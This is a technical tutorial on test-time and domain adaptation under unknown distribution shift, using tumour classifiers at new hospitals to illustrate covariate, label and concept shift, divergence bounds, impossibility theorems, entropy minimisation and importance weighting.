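# Adapting models to unlabelled test data when the distribution shift is unknown

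## What does a learner know about the test distribution?

Adapting a model to unlabelled test data means changing a trained model, or its predictions, using inputs like those it will meet in use but without their correct answers, or labels. This is appealing because models often do worse on inputs from a new place, and labelling inputs usually costs much more than collecting them. The research goes by several names, including domain adaptation, test-time adaptation and transductive learning, which mostly indicate how much of the new data the learner may see, and when. How far we can trust the result depends on this access and on what the learner has to assume about how the new data differ from the old.

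### Labelled training and the assumption behind it

In ordinary supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples, each with an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and picks from a set $H$ of candidate rules a rule $h$ that makes few errors on them. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of diagnosing patients. The inputs are measurements such as blood pressure, the labels are "healthy" and "disease", and the goal is to diagnose patients who are not among the examples.

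That works if old and new patients are independent draws from the same distribution (statisticians write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Let $\hat e(h)$ be the share of errors on $n$ training examples, and $e(h)$ the share the rule would make over all possible patients. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e(h) - \hat e(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log |H| + \log \frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

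With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.03, so a rule with a 5% error rate in training should have an error rate of no more than about 8% on new patients. But $e(h)$ is the error on the training distribution. The error rate at a hospital in another city can be different, and the formula doesn't limit it.

### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

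Pathologists look for the spread of breast cancer in thin slices of lymph node. The slices are nearly colourless, so a laboratory stains them, normally with haematoxylin (purple, for the cell nuclei) and eosin (pink, for most of the rest), and then scans them. Laboratories differ in their recipes and their scanners. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying distribution shift, includes a task based on such scans from five hospitals. The input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, the label is whether it contains tumour, and the training and test patches come from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the sizes: 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at another one. (In the guarantee above, $n$ counts independent examples, and patches from 30 slides are nowhere near 302,436 of those.)

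Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, found that a classifier trained in the ordinary way was 85.8% accurate on unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.8% accurate on patches from a new hospital.

Staining is the main suspected cause of the shift, and its effect can be studied almost in isolation with PLISM, a public data set that shows the same tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a matching test on PLISM with seven pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides. Each model was given a patch and had to find the same spot of tissue under other conditions among 256 candidates. The models as published found it 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner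 changed, and 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed. The stain comparison is slightly unfair because differently stained slices are neighbours from the same block and do not contain exactly the same cells, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Newer models still encode which hospital an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, predicted the hospital from the internal features of 20 such models with a balanced accuracy (the average over hospitals) of 0.91 to 1.00. This becomes harmful when, for example, one hospital has contributed mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, because a classifier can then reach a low training error using colour alone.

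In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) trace this problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. They also report that adding the new site's data to the training set restores performance there, but that performance can be nearly random again at a third site.

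### Kinds of shift

The training distribution $P_{tr}$ and the test distribution $P_{te}$ are both over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift the inputs change in frequency and the meaning of each input stays the same:

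$$P_{te}(x) \neq P_{tr}(x), \qquad P_{te}(y \mid x) = P_{tr}(y \mid x).$$

For example, the new hospital has older patients, so some kinds of tissue appear more often, but any given patch is as likely to be tumour as before.

Under label shift the classes change in frequency, and each class looks as it did:

$$P_{te}(y) \neq P_{tr}(y), \qquad P_{te}(x \mid y) = P_{tr}(x \mid y).$$

A cancer centre that receives a whole region's advanced cases will see more tumour per slide than a district hospital. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a seasonal example in which a chest X-ray model, trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, starts flagging 5% of patients in January.

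Under concept shift the label that goes with an input changes:

$$P_{te}(y \mid x) \neq P_{tr}(y \mid x).$$

Pathologists at the new hospital may mark small clusters of stray tumour cells that their colleagues elsewhere left unmarked. Definitions do differ in practice. Lasko and colleagues mention a sepsis model from the health-record software vendor Epic. Its measured performance dropped at least partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

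Staining differences don't fit well into any of these categories. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies them separately as acquisition shift, in which the anatomy is the same but the image differs. They can change $P(y \mid x)$, which covariate shift assumes is fixed, even though a tissue's diagnosis doesn't depend on its colour. Tumour nuclei tend to stain dark, but a laboratory that stains heavily darkens healthy nuclei too. Patches that look equally dark may then be mostly tumour at one hospital and mostly healthy at another.

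### What "unknown shift" means

A shift is unknown when the learner does not know which of these descriptions holds. This causes problems even in a toy example, adapted from one that Lipton and colleagues mention, where the only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose that during training one patient in 1,000 has pneumonia, and that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 8% of the others. A coughing patient then has about a 1% chance of having pneumonia. A month later, the share of patients who cough has risen from 8.1% to 11.6%, but no new diagnoses are available.

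The increase in coughing could have any of three explanations, and the unlabelled data would be identical under each. People who cough may have become more willing to visit the clinic. This is covariate shift, and the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia stays at 1%. Pneumonia may instead be spreading, which is label shift. Its prevalence must then have reached 5% to produce so much coughing, and the probability rises to 34%. Or a common cold may be going round, in which case the probability falls to about 0.7% and neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the change.

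Data from real hospitals also combine several kinds of shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* considers the five types of shift that Castro and colleagues distinguish and finds all five relevant to its data. At Duke University, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD. The Emory patients were younger than the Duke patients, and the iCAD patients were older. The iCAD data did not record race, so racial differences between that set and the others could not be checked.

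The *WILDS* training and test sets each contain equal numbers of tumour and normal tissue patches, which in effect rules out label shift. Data from a real hospital come with no such guarantee. Castro and colleagues point out that without any guarantee about the shift, performance on the test distribution can be arbitrarily poor.

### Induction, transduction and semi-supervised learning

Most machine learning is inductive. The algorithm derives a general rule from labelled examples, and the rule can then label any input. In transductive learning, the learner receives the labelled examples together with a finite list of test inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$, and returns only a label for each of them, not a general rule.

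Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, made the case for this approach with the advice "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A general rule must label every patch that any laboratory could ever produce, while a pathologist with ten slides needs labels only for those ten. A correct general rule would provide them but isn't necessary, and limited data may be enough to label the ten slides but too little to learn the general rule. The test patches can also provide information that a rule derived from the training slides alone would miss. If they fall into two clearly separate groups, that hints at where tumour ends and normal tissue begins.

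Following Vapnik's argument leaves the learner with no rule for labelling new slides. An eleventh slide therefore means repeating the work, which may change the labels of the first ten. The same patch can even receive different labels depending on which other patches are labelled with it, and this is hard to explain to a patient.

Semi-supervised learning also combines labelled and unlabelled examples, but it usually produces a rule for future inputs. In its standard form, both sets come from the same distribution, as when a hospital has 30 annotated slides and 3,000 more of its own without annotations. The new hospital breaks that condition because its unlabelled slides look different from the labelled ones. Transduction does not require the test inputs to resemble the training inputs, but it needs some assumption that connects the two to label the test inputs well.

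### What the learner may see

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts much of this field by how the test inputs arrive. Extending this scheme at both ends gives a scale of assumptions about the learner's access to test data, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

| What the learner sees of the test distribution | Usual name | A hospital situation |
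|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | A company trains a classifier on slides from three hospitals and sells it, unchanged, to a fourth |
| One input | Test-time instance adaptation | A clinic sends in a single patch for a second opinion and wants the result at once |
| A small batch | Test-time batch adaptation | A technician scans one tray of slides, and the model starts afresh with the next tray |
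| A stream, in order | Online test-time adaptation | The classifier runs beside the scanner for months; each slide comes past once, and the model carries over what it has learned |
| The complete unlabelled test set | Test-time or source-free domain adaptation (transductive) | Researchers want labels for an archive of old slides, all of them already scanned |
| A large separate unlabelled sample | Unsupervised domain adaptation | The hospital hands over last year's slides, and the classifier will serve next year's patients |
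| A few test labels | Few-shot or semi-supervised domain adaptation | A pathologist spends an afternoon marking tumours on a handful of local slides |
| Many test labels | Fine-tuning, or supervised domain adaptation | The hospital pays for a local annotated collection as large as the original one |

The ranking is approximate in places, because whether a complete test set is worth more than a separate sample depends on the problem. The test set contains exactly the inputs that matter, while a separate sample can be far larger but contain none of them. In the extended version of *WILDS*, the learner gets 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital, none of which are scored, so the score tests whether it has found a rule for the hospital. The literature also uses the term "transductive" loosely. Liang and colleagues apply it to domain adaptation in general, although a learner in the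 *WILDS* setting never sees the scored patches in advance.

What counts as one input also matters. A slide in the training set above supplies about 10,000 patches. That is plenty for sampling one patient's tissue, but it is only one example of the hospital's staining, because the laboratory stained the slide once. A hospital with one slide is therefore in the second or third row of the table, depending on what the learner is trying to find out about.

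### Training data and tuning data

Two other facts can change the problem without changing what the learner sees of the test distribution. The first is whether the training data are still available. Hospitals are often not allowed to share their patients' images, so a new hospital may receive only the trained model. Liang and colleagues mention earlier work in which the user had even less, either a classifier they could query without seeing its parameters or only the average features of each class. Without the old slides, the learner can't compare them with the new ones to measure how the staining differs, and has to rely on whatever information about the old slides the model retains.

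A learner may also have labelled data from a third distribution. Adaptation methods have settings, such as how far to change the model and when to stop, which are usually chosen for their accuracy on labelled examples. The test hospital has no labelled examples, so the tumour task uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for tuning and a fifth for testing. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled patches from the fourth and argue that this leaks no information about the fifth. That seems right, but many users won't have labelled slides from a second unfamiliar hospital, and settings that suit one new hospital will suit another only if the two shifts are alike. A hospital that tries to repeat a published result without such slides faces a harder problem than the one in the paper.

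## When can unlabelled test inputs help at all?

A new hospital can usually collect as many unlabelled patches as it likes. But without some assumption about how labels relate to inputs, even an unlimited number may provide no information about which patches contain tumour.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose every tumour patch from the training hospitals has dark, irregular nuclei and every healthy patch has pale, round ones. Two rules then fit the training data perfectly. The colour rule labels a patch "tumour" if its nuclei are dark, and the shape rule does so if they are irregular. The new hospital stains more heavily, and in 30% of its patches the nuclei are dark but round. The colour rule labels these patches "tumour", and the shape rule labels them "healthy".

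Suppose two worlds have identical training slides and unlabelled patches, but the colour rule is right about every patch in one world and the shape rule is right about every patch in the other. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to make the same predictions. Whatever label it gives a dark, round patch will be wrong in one of them.

More generally, let $D$ be the set of inputs on which two well-fitting rules disagree, and let $g$ be the rule that the learner returns. If $e_1(g)$ and $e_2(g)$ are its test error rates in the two worlds, then

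$$e_1(g) + e_2(g) \ge P_{te}(D), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max\{e_1(g), e_2(g)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}P_{te}(D).$$

In the example, every learner has an error rate of at least 15% in one of the worlds. This limit can't be raised, because tossing a coin for each dark, round patch gives an expected error rate of exactly 15% in both. The number of unlabelled patches doesn't appear in the inequality, so collecting more of them doesn't lower the limit.

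The patches still have some use for a learner that has found both rules (later sections describe methods that search for such pairs). It can count the patches on which the rules disagree to see how much the choice between them matters. If it is allowed to abstain, it can leave those patches unlabelled.

The limit also concerns the worse of the two worlds. A pathologist who is 90% sure that shape is what matters can follow the shape rule and expect an error rate of only 3%. But that confidence comes from knowing about tumours. By Bayes' rule, the unlabelled inputs $U$ change the odds between the worlds only through the ratio in the middle:

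$$\frac{P(\text{shape} \mid U)}{P(\text{colour} \mid U)} = \frac{P(U \mid \text{shape})}{P(U \mid \text{colour})} \times \frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})}.$$

That ratio is 1 here, because the two worlds produce the same inputs equally often. To learn anything about the labels from $U$, a learner needs an assumption that makes some inputs more probable in one world than in the other.

### An upper limit on the test error

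The two worlds give a lower limit on the error. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper one. For every rule $h$ in the set $H$ of candidate rules,

$$e_{te}(h) \le e_{tr}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_H(P_{tr}, P_{te}) + \lambda.$$

Here $e_{tr}(h)$ is the error rate on the training distribution. The divergence $d_H$ compares how often two candidate rules disagree on training inputs and on test inputs, for the pair of rules where the difference is largest:

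$$d_H(P_{tr}, P_{te}) = 2 \max_{h, h' \in H} \left| P_{tr}\big(h(x) \neq h'(x)\big) - P_{te}\big(h(x) \neq h'(x)\big) \right|.$$

Changes that affect no such disagreement don't count, for example a new logo in the corner of each scan, if no candidate rule uses it. The last term, $\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[e_{tr}(h) + e_{te}(h)]$, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in $H$ achieves.

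To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best rule. If $h$ is wrong about a test input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $e_{te}(h)$ is at most $e_{te}(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on test inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_H$. Whenever they disagree on a training input, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate on training inputs is at most $e_{tr}(h) + e_{tr}(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

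If $H$ contains only the colour rule and the shape rule, the training error is 0, half the divergence is 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0 in either world because one of the rules is right everywhere. The bound on the test error is therefore 30%, which is the error rate of whichever rule is wrong.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) describe a method that takes equally many unlabelled inputs from each distribution, marks each one as training or test, and looks for the classifier that best separates the two groups. Each candidate classifier is built from two rules in $H$ and returns 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. If the best candidate misclassifies a share $a$ of the training inputs and a share $b$ of the test inputs, the estimated divergence is $2(1 - a - b)$. The estimate is 0 when the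 classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it separates the groups perfectly.

Suppose this classifier correctly classifies 91% of each hospital's patches. That is the lowest balanced accuracy Grisi and colleagues found when they predicted hospitals from the features of pathology models. Half the divergence is then 0.82, so the bound allows a test error of 82% even if its other terms are zero. The bound covers the worst case, and real shifts can be much milder. The tumour classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained had an error rate of about 29% at its new hospital.

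Estimating the divergence from finite samples adds another term to the bound,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v \log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and $v$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. A linear rule over nine features has $v = 10$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the term is then about 0.57 for 10,000 inputs from each hospital and 0.09 for 600,000. Choosing a more flexible $H$ increases the term and often the divergence too, because flexible classifiers find it easier to separate the two groups.

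No amount of unlabelled data will do the same for $\lambda$, which includes the error of a rule on the test distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are points on a line and each candidate rule is a threshold, with label 1 to its left and label 0 to its right. With 2,000 evenly spaced points, the test inputs are the leftmost point and every second point after it. The rest are training inputs, all with label 0. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal shares of the two sets, so half the divergence is only 0.001. The learner has the same data whether the test labels are all 0 or all 1, but $\lambda$ differs greatly. If they are all 0, a threshold at the far left labels every point correctly and $\lambda = 0$. If they are all 1, every threshold does badly on at least one of the two sets, and $\lambda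 = 0.999$.

This is a problem for a popular approach that trains a network to give patches from both hospitals the same distribution of features. Matching the features reduces the divergence, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which matching features and low training error don't lead to low test error. A network could give the new hospital's healthy patches the features of the old hospital's tumours, and vice versa. If healthy and tumour patches were equally common at both hospitals, the two feature distributions would match perfectly, and every prediction at the new hospital would be wrong.

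### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that neither a small divergence alone nor a small $\lambda$ alone is enough to guarantee that a learner will succeed, even if the learner knows that covariate shift holds. The theorems apply to every learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, however many there are and however it processes them.

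Both theorems assume covariate shift. One also assumes a small $\lambda$, and the other a small divergence. Neither combination is enough. However small $\lambda$ or the divergence has to be, there are training and test distributions for which every learner can fail. For each learner and each pair of sample sizes, some labelling of the test inputs satisfies the assumptions but, with probability at least 1/2, leaves the learner with an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two classes.

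The theorem also places conditions on $H$. When $\lambda$ is small, $H$ must behave like a set of thresholds on some part of the input space. (Formally, the sets of inputs that the rules label 1 there must be nested, and there must be more than two of them.) When the divergence is small, the VC dimension of $H$ must be much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which is true of any finite VC dimension if there are infinitely many inputs. Most practical classifiers meet these conditions.

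Both proofs construct two worlds. In the proof for small divergence, both worlds use the interleaved points, with test labels that are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. In the proof for small $\lambda$, every test input comes from a corner of the input space that contains only a tiny fraction of the training inputs. A rule can be wrong about that whole corner with almost no increase in training error, so in either world some rule does well on both the training and test data.

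By the bound above, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Ben-David and colleagues therefore describe covariate shift as "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". This is a little misleading outside their constructions. In those constructions, no test input ever occurs among the training inputs, so the assumption that each input keeps its label means very little.

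Another pair of examples from the same paper shows the effect of overlap between the training and test inputs. In both, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. All the test inputs lie above 0.9. The learner chooses a threshold and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the training inputs above 0.9. A learner that gives more weight to training examples resembling the test inputs will choose a threshold of 1 instead. This reduces the test error from 100% to 0 if the labels above 0.9 are still 1, as covariate shift requires, but increases it from 0 to 100% if they have changed to 0.

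Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs can help even though they contain no information about the labels. They show which part of the line the threshold needs to fit, which helps because no single threshold fits the whole line. The learner still needs to know that covariate shift holds, and it can't tell this from the unlabelled inputs because they are the same whether or not it holds.

### How many unlabelled inputs might be necessary

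Even when training and test inputs overlap, adaptation can require impractical amounts of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a problem that looks almost trivial. All test inputs have the same label, and the learner knows this, so one labelled test example would be enough to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". Covariate shift holds, the divergence is zero, and every input is at least half as probable in training as in testing.

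Let $|X|$ be the number of possible inputs. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$, if

$$n_{\text{labelled}} + n_{\text{unlabelled}} < \sqrt{\big(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta)\big)\,|X|}.$$

The first number counts labelled training examples and the second counts unlabelled test inputs, so either sample can make up part of the total.

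A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a random half of all possible inputs have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. Training inputs come from both halves, but test inputs come from only one. The learner can find out which one only if a test input also occurs among its labelled training examples. As with shared birthdays in a room of people, a match becomes likely once the number of examples is around the square root of the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image patch of 96 by 96 pixels has $2^{9216}$ possible values, so the learner would need around $2^{4608}$ examples.

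Unlabelled inputs help in this problem. With a million possible inputs and 100 labelled training examples, a sample of 100 unlabelled test inputs has about a 1% chance of containing one of the training inputs, while a sample of 100,000 will produce about ten matches. Ben-David and Urner prove a more general version, in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension much as it does in ordinary supervised learning.

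Their learner discards every training example whose input doesn't appear among the unlabelled test inputs, then fits a rule to the rest. Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so for these the learner divides the input space into small boxes and keeps the training examples that share a box with a test input. The guarantee then requires, among other things, that nearby test inputs have the same label and that there are enough unlabelled inputs to cover the boxes. If there are ten features between 0 and 1, and all inputs within a distance of 0.5 of each other share a label, there are about 100 million boxes. Practical methods use much less data and rely on stronger assumptions about the labels.

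### Why ordinary training ignores unlabelled inputs

A classifier trained in the standard way doesn't use unlabelled inputs at all. In *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, Zhou and Levine (2021) explain why with a probabilistic model. The inputs come from a distribution with parameters $\phi$, and the label of each input comes from a classifier $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ with parameters $\theta$. Before seeing any data, the standard model treats $\theta$ and $\phi$ as independent. After $n$ labelled examples and $m$ unlabelled inputs $x'_j$,

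$$p(\theta, \phi \mid \text{data}) \propto \left[ p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) \right] \times \left[ p(\phi) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \phi) \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(x'_j \mid \phi) \right].$$

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the bracket with $\phi$. Their missing labels contribute nothing to the bracket with $\theta$, because the probabilities of all possible labels add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is. The posterior over $\theta$ is therefore the same with a million unlabelled patches as with none. Non-Bayesian training usually chooses the $\theta$ that maximises the product of the $p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$, which has no factor for an unlabelled patch, so unlabelled patches don't affect that choice either.

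In 2000, Seeger proposed letting $\theta$ depend on $\phi$ in semi-supervised learning, replacing $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid \phi)$. Unlabelled inputs then provide information about $\phi$, and through $\phi$ about the classifier. Zhou and Levine extended this to covariate shift by using separate parameters for the training inputs and the test inputs but a single $\theta$ for both. The modeller still has to specify how $\theta$ depends on the input parameters.

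### Clusters, causes and confident predictions

The most common answer is that unlabelled test inputs can help when the cluster assumption holds, meaning that inputs in the same dense group share a label. Boundaries between classes must then run through regions with few inputs. Suppose a darkness score averages 3 for healthy patches and 7 for tumour patches at the training hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each class, and the classifier labels patches above 5 as tumour. At the new hospital, heavier staining adds 1.5 to every score. The old threshold now misclassifies about 24% of healthy patches, but the unlabelled scores form two groups with a gap around 6.5. Moving the threshold there reduces the error on healthy patches to about 0.2% and raises the error on tumour patches from almost zero to about 0.2%.

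If the staining adds 4 instead of 1.5, the gap between the two groups is just as clear, but nearly all patches in both groups lie above the old threshold. A learner that labels each group according to the old classifier's predictions will therefore label both as tumour. The clusters show where a boundary might be, but other information is needed to determine which side is tumour. Clusters can also reflect a difference other than tumour status, such as the use of two scanners in the same laboratory.

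In the colour and shape example, whether unlabelled inputs help depends on where the dark, round patches lie. If these patches merge gradually into the healthy ones, the colour rule's boundary cuts through a dense group, so the cluster assumption excludes the colour world. If they form a separate group, both worlds satisfy the assumption, and the unlabelled inputs don't help the learner choose between them.

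Cause and effect can provide another link between inputs and labels. When a disease causes the measurements, the distribution of inputs is a mixture with one component for each class, $P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, so it carries information about the classes. The clinic in the coughing example could infer a pneumonia rate of 5% under label shift because it assumed that pneumonia caused coughing as often as before. When the input causes the label, as when an insurer makes a decision based on a patient's file, the distribution of files may carry no information about the insurer's rule.

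Even in the favourable direction, the learner needs some knowledge of what each class looks like, because a mixture of classes can usually be split in many ways. The causal direction is also unclear for tumour labels, because the disease causes the tissue's appearance, but the recorded label is a pathologist's judgement, which may depend on that appearance.

Zhou and Levine use a different assumption, that inputs probably have clear labels. Someone who uses a classifier for cars and bicycles will mostly show it pictures of one or the other. They express this through the entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and about 0.69 for an even split between two classes. Classifiers with lower average entropy on the test inputs receive a higher prior probability. With a broad prior $\mu(\theta)$ that ignores the inputs, the learner then maximises

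$$\log \mu(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) - \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x'_j, \theta)\big).$$

The last term is entropy minimisation, which many adaptation methods use without deriving it from a model. Suppose two classifiers fit the training data equally well. On the 30% of patches where their predictions differ, one relies on shape and gives "healthy" a probability of 99%, while the other relies on colour and gives "tumour" a probability of 70%. Elsewhere they are equally confident. Their average entropies differ by about 0.17, so with $\alpha = 10$ the term multiplies the odds in favour of the shape classifier by about five.

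If the colour classifier had been the more confident one, the odds would have moved just as far in its favour, because the term rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. The term averages over the test inputs, so a larger sample doesn't make it stronger. Its weight depends on $\alpha$, which the user has to choose.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, Brahma and Rai (2022) replace the entropy with a penalty for departing from pseudo-labels generated by an average of the model's earlier versions. In effect, they assume that those earlier versions were mostly right.

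Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, treat entropy, pseudo-labels and several alternatives as choices within one model. Where Bayes' rule needs the probability of the test inputs $U$ given the classifier, they put

$$\exp\big(-\beta\, \ell(U, \theta)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is any loss that a learner can compute without labels and $\beta$ sets how much the new inputs count. With $\beta = 0$ the test inputs have no effect, as in the standard model. Ordinary Bayesian learning results if $\beta = 1$ and $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the inputs under an explicit model of how each class generates them. With any other loss, the choice of $\ell$ decides what an unlabelled input counts as evidence for.

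Corrales and Ríos Insua also note that minimising entropy from random starting parameters would most likely give poor predictions. A trained model has a better chance because its boundary already fits the training data well, so it may need to move only a short way to reach the right gap if the shift is modest.

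## What can be done when the kind of shift is known?

Sometimes a hospital knows what kind of shift to expect. A new geriatric ward changes which patients arrive (covariate shift), and an epidemic changes how many of them are ill (label shift). Each of these shifts has a standard correction, which uses unlabelled test inputs to estimate how much the frequencies of inputs or labels have changed. Concept shift has no standard correction because, as Kouw and Loog point out, nobody can estimate how labels depend on inputs without observing the two together.

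### Importance weights for covariate shift

An average over the test distribution can be rewritten as a weighted average over the training distribution, provided that every test example could also occur in training. For the error rate of a rule $h$,

$$e_{te}(h) = \sum_y \int \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]\; \frac{P_{te}(x,y)}{P_{tr}(x,y)}\; P_{tr}(x,y)\, dx.$$

The fraction is the example's importance weight. In general, estimating it takes labels from both distributions. Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

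$$w(x) = \frac{P_{te}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)}.$$

This ratio depends only on the inputs. Given the ratio, a learner can estimate the test error from $n$ labelled training examples as $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$. It can also train by minimising this sum or a smoother version of it.

Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the training examples but 91% of the patients at a geriatric hospital. Each older patient in the training set gets a weight of 9.1, and each younger one gets a weight of 0.1. If a rule is wrong about 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones, its training error is 6.5%. Its weighted error is 18.7%, which will be its error rate at the geriatric hospital.

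Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this weighting helps. The density ratio gives the best weights in large samples if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its candidates describes the true relation between inputs and labels. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. Weighting helped in the earlier threshold example because no single threshold fitted the whole line. If one had, weighting would only have made the estimate noisier.

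In practice the learner has to estimate the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, fit the ratio directly and call it naive to estimate the two densities first and then divide. As Kouw and Loog describe the method, $w(x)$ is a sum of fixed basis functions with adjustable coefficients. The learner chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of $\log w(x')$ over the test inputs, while keeping the average weight of the training inputs close to 1. Without that constraint, it could increase the objective indefinitely by making every weight larger.

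An ordinary classifier can also supply the weights. The learner pools $n$ training inputs with $m$ test inputs, marks each one by where it came from, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability $c(x)$ that an input came from the test set. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)} = \frac{m\,P_{te}(x)}{n\,P_{tr}(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

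With equal numbers of inputs from each side, a patient over 80 has a $c$ of about 0.90, which recovers the weight of 9.1. Lipton and colleagues object that when the classifier is a logistic regression, no theory shows that the weights are correct. The identity is exact only when $c$ is the true probability, and the weights are very sensitive to errors in $c$ near 1. Raising $c$ from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly doubles the weight, from 9 to 19, and a $c$ of 0.99 gives 99.

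### How many examples are left

Large weights mean that a few examples determine the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average. In the geriatric example, 1,000 training examples comprise 900 with weight 0.1 and 100 with weight 9.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 8,290, so $n_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000{,}000 / 8{,}290 \approx 121$. The hospital has collected 1,000 labels and has the use of about 121, little more than the number of patients over 80.

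This is not an extreme case. Guessing "test" for every patient over 80 and "training" for everyone else would be right about 90% of the time. Grisi and colleagues told hospitals apart at least that well using pathology models' features, so the loss from weighting tissue images on those features would probably be at least as large.

Kouw and Loog give an example in which the effective sample size collapses. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs follow one with the same mean but variance $\sigma^2$. For $\sigma^2$ between 1 and 2, the effective share of the sample tends to $\sigma\sqrt{2 - \sigma^2}$ as the sample grows, which is 87% at a variance of 1.5 and 44% at 1.9. From 2 upwards, the weights have infinite variance, and one example is likely to receive almost all the weight, in which case a classifier trained with these weights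 fits that one example.

They also quote a guarantee for importance weighting, which bounds the gap between a rule's test error and its weighted training error. The bound shrinks as $n$ increases and grows with the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure that rises with the average squared weight. The further apart the distributions are, the more labelled examples the learner needs for the same guarantee, and if the divergence is infinite there is no guarantee. Lipton and colleagues remark that a learner may prefer the biased answer from unweighted training to the unbiased but high-variance answer from weighted training.

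### Test inputs without a training counterpart

Weighting cannot create examples that the training set lacks. In the example with the colour rule and the shape rule, no training patch resembled the 30% of test patches with dark, round nuclei, so both rules have zero training error under any weighting.

If the weights were correct, their average over the training distribution would equal the share of the test distribution that the training distribution covers, which is 70% here. An average well below 1 would therefore be a sign that part of the test distribution is not covered. But the method of Sugiyama and colleagues, like several related ones, forces the average to be close to 1, which hides the problem.

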